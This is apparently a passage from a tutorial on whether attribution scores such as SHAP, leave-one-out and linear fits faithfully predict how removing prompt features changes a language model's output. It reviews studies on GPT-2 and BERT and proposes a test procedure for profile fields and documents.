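There are seven possible removals, since two rows each cover two cases. Leave-one-out is exactly right for six of them and off by 3 for the other, which removes both documents. The largest error is 2 for Shapley values and 1.5 for the linear fit. Calling scores faithful makes sense only if we name the set of changes they are supposed to predict. Leave-one-out is perfectly faithful if the set contains only single removals, but if it contains all seven and the tolerance is 2, leave-one-out fails and the other two methods pass.

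Madsen and colleagues argue that SHAP on an ordinary model usually violates validity, because the model never learned what a missing input means. They propose changing the training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a familiar input. They work at Guide Labs, which built the model, so they have an interest in finding the usual methods inadequate. Their argument is strong for prompts with half the words missing, but weaker for prompts with a whole profile field or document removed, because these usually still read as ordinary prompts. However, an outsider can't check what a commercial model was trained on.

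Validity also matters less to an operator deciding whether to delete a field, because any loss is real even if the shorter prompt is unusual.

### SHAP inside GPT-2

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP scores with interventions on a model's internal activity. The features were 32,768 patterns of activity in one layer of GPT-2 Small, rather than parts of a prompt. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activity into simpler patterns, had found them. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

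The researchers trained classifiers to predict from these patterns whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP and two gradient methods to score the patterns that influenced each classifier's predictions. Then they strengthened one pattern at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another (rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80 over 116 patterns), but they agreed much more weakly with the interventions.

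| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

None of the correlations with direction is distinguishable from zero. When researchers run many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so Xie and Al-Moubayed applied a correction. Only 6 of the 15 associations for the two classifiers remained significant. Three of those six are the same result, because SHAP and the gradient methods give identical scores for a linear classifier. When the researchers drew ten random samples of 20 patterns, none of the 150 associations remained significant after correction across all 150. But the samples were small, and SHAP's average correlation with the size of the effect was still 0.26 for the linear classifier, so a weak relationship seems more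 likely than none.

But this is only partly due to SHAP, because the scores explain the classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2. The SHAP values were exact for the linear classifier, but they would still mispredict GPT-2's behavior if GPT-2 used different patterns to predict its next word. Using SHAP on a random forest to explain the language model whose answers the forest was trained on is the same mistake.

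In another test, the researchers deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short emotional clause to a neutral one. They then checked whether SHAP scored patterns whose activity had changed higher than others. It did so 79% of the time after an insertion but only 52% after a deletion, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion causes many small changes instead of a few large ones.

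The study covers one layer and one task, so its correlations don't transfer to profile fields and documents, though its warning about agreement between methods still applies. In the ibuprofen example, leave-one-out, Shapley values and the linear fit rank the features identically, but all three underestimate the loss from removing both documents.

### Convincing explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, but a plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, because a model may not use the evidence a person would. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model still chose the same one of four options in 64.0% of cases. A person would mark the question as essential, but for many of these answers a faithful method would give it a low score.

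For three models, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the highest-scoring tokens overlapped with the words that people had marked as reasons. This overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate against random tokens (below 0.04 in absolute value). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than roughly 0.14, but a strong one would have been obvious. MExGen's user study found a similar mismatch between people's preferences and the results of removal tests.

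Asking doctors to rate the scores for a medical assistant's answer can show whether they understand them, but we have to run the model to find out whether the scores are correct. A list with "takes lithium" first and a warning leaflet second would satisfy most doctors, even if the model had ignored the leaflet and relied on knowledge from its training. A list that gave the highest score to a line about answer length would look wrong, but it might correctly explain the wording of the recorded answer.

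### A test for profiles and documents

Someone who wants to rely on scores for their own system can test them on input changes that the scoring method did not use. Suppose the system uses ten profile fields and five documents, which makes 15 features.

1. Fix the features, the removal rule, the value function and the model version. Decide whether the search runs again when a field is missing.
2. Compute the scores, for example with Kernel SHAP and 100 runs. Compute leave-one-out effects as a baseline, which takes 16 runs.
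3. Choose the test edits and set aside any that either method has already used. Include realistic ones, such as removing the whole profile, all the documents or two documents that repeat each other.
4. Write down the predicted change for each edit before running it. For a removal, the predicted loss is the sum of the scores of the removed features.
5. Run the edits and record the average error, the largest error and how often the prediction had the right sign.
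6. Repeat this for a few dozen questions, and compare the methods question by question.

The test edits should not include removals of a single feature, because leave-one-out has already measured their effects and would automatically predict them correctly. Random removals of half the features would favor ContextCite. A fair mix of edits reflects the changes that users and operators make, so most of the test prompts should stay fairly close to the full prompt.

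We should also choose the error measure in advance. Over the seven removals in the ibuprofen example, leave-one-out has the smallest average error, 0.43, compared with 0.64 for the linear fit and 0.71 for Shapley values. If we square the errors before averaging them, the linear fit has the smallest average and leave-one-out the largest, because leave-one-out predicts six removals exactly but makes a large error on the other. An operator who worries about losing the whole document collection should care more about that error than about the six exact predictions.

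We have to predict the effects of value swaps separately, because they depend on the replacement value. Replacing "takes lithium" with "takes no medication" can change the answer far more than replacing it with "takes warfarin", so no single score can predict both effects. To predict a swap's effect, we have to compute the scores with the same replacement value and then test them on combinations that weren't used to compute them, such as the swap together with a missing document. Inverting a stated preference is also a value swap, so a score computed by deleting the preference is a poor guide to the effect of inverting it.

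If SHAP or LIME predicts the unseen edits clearly better than the sum of leave-one-out effects, the extra runs were worthwhile. If not, leave-one-out predicts them equally well in this case with 16 runs instead of 100, and the operator can use the other 84 to directly test the edits they care about.
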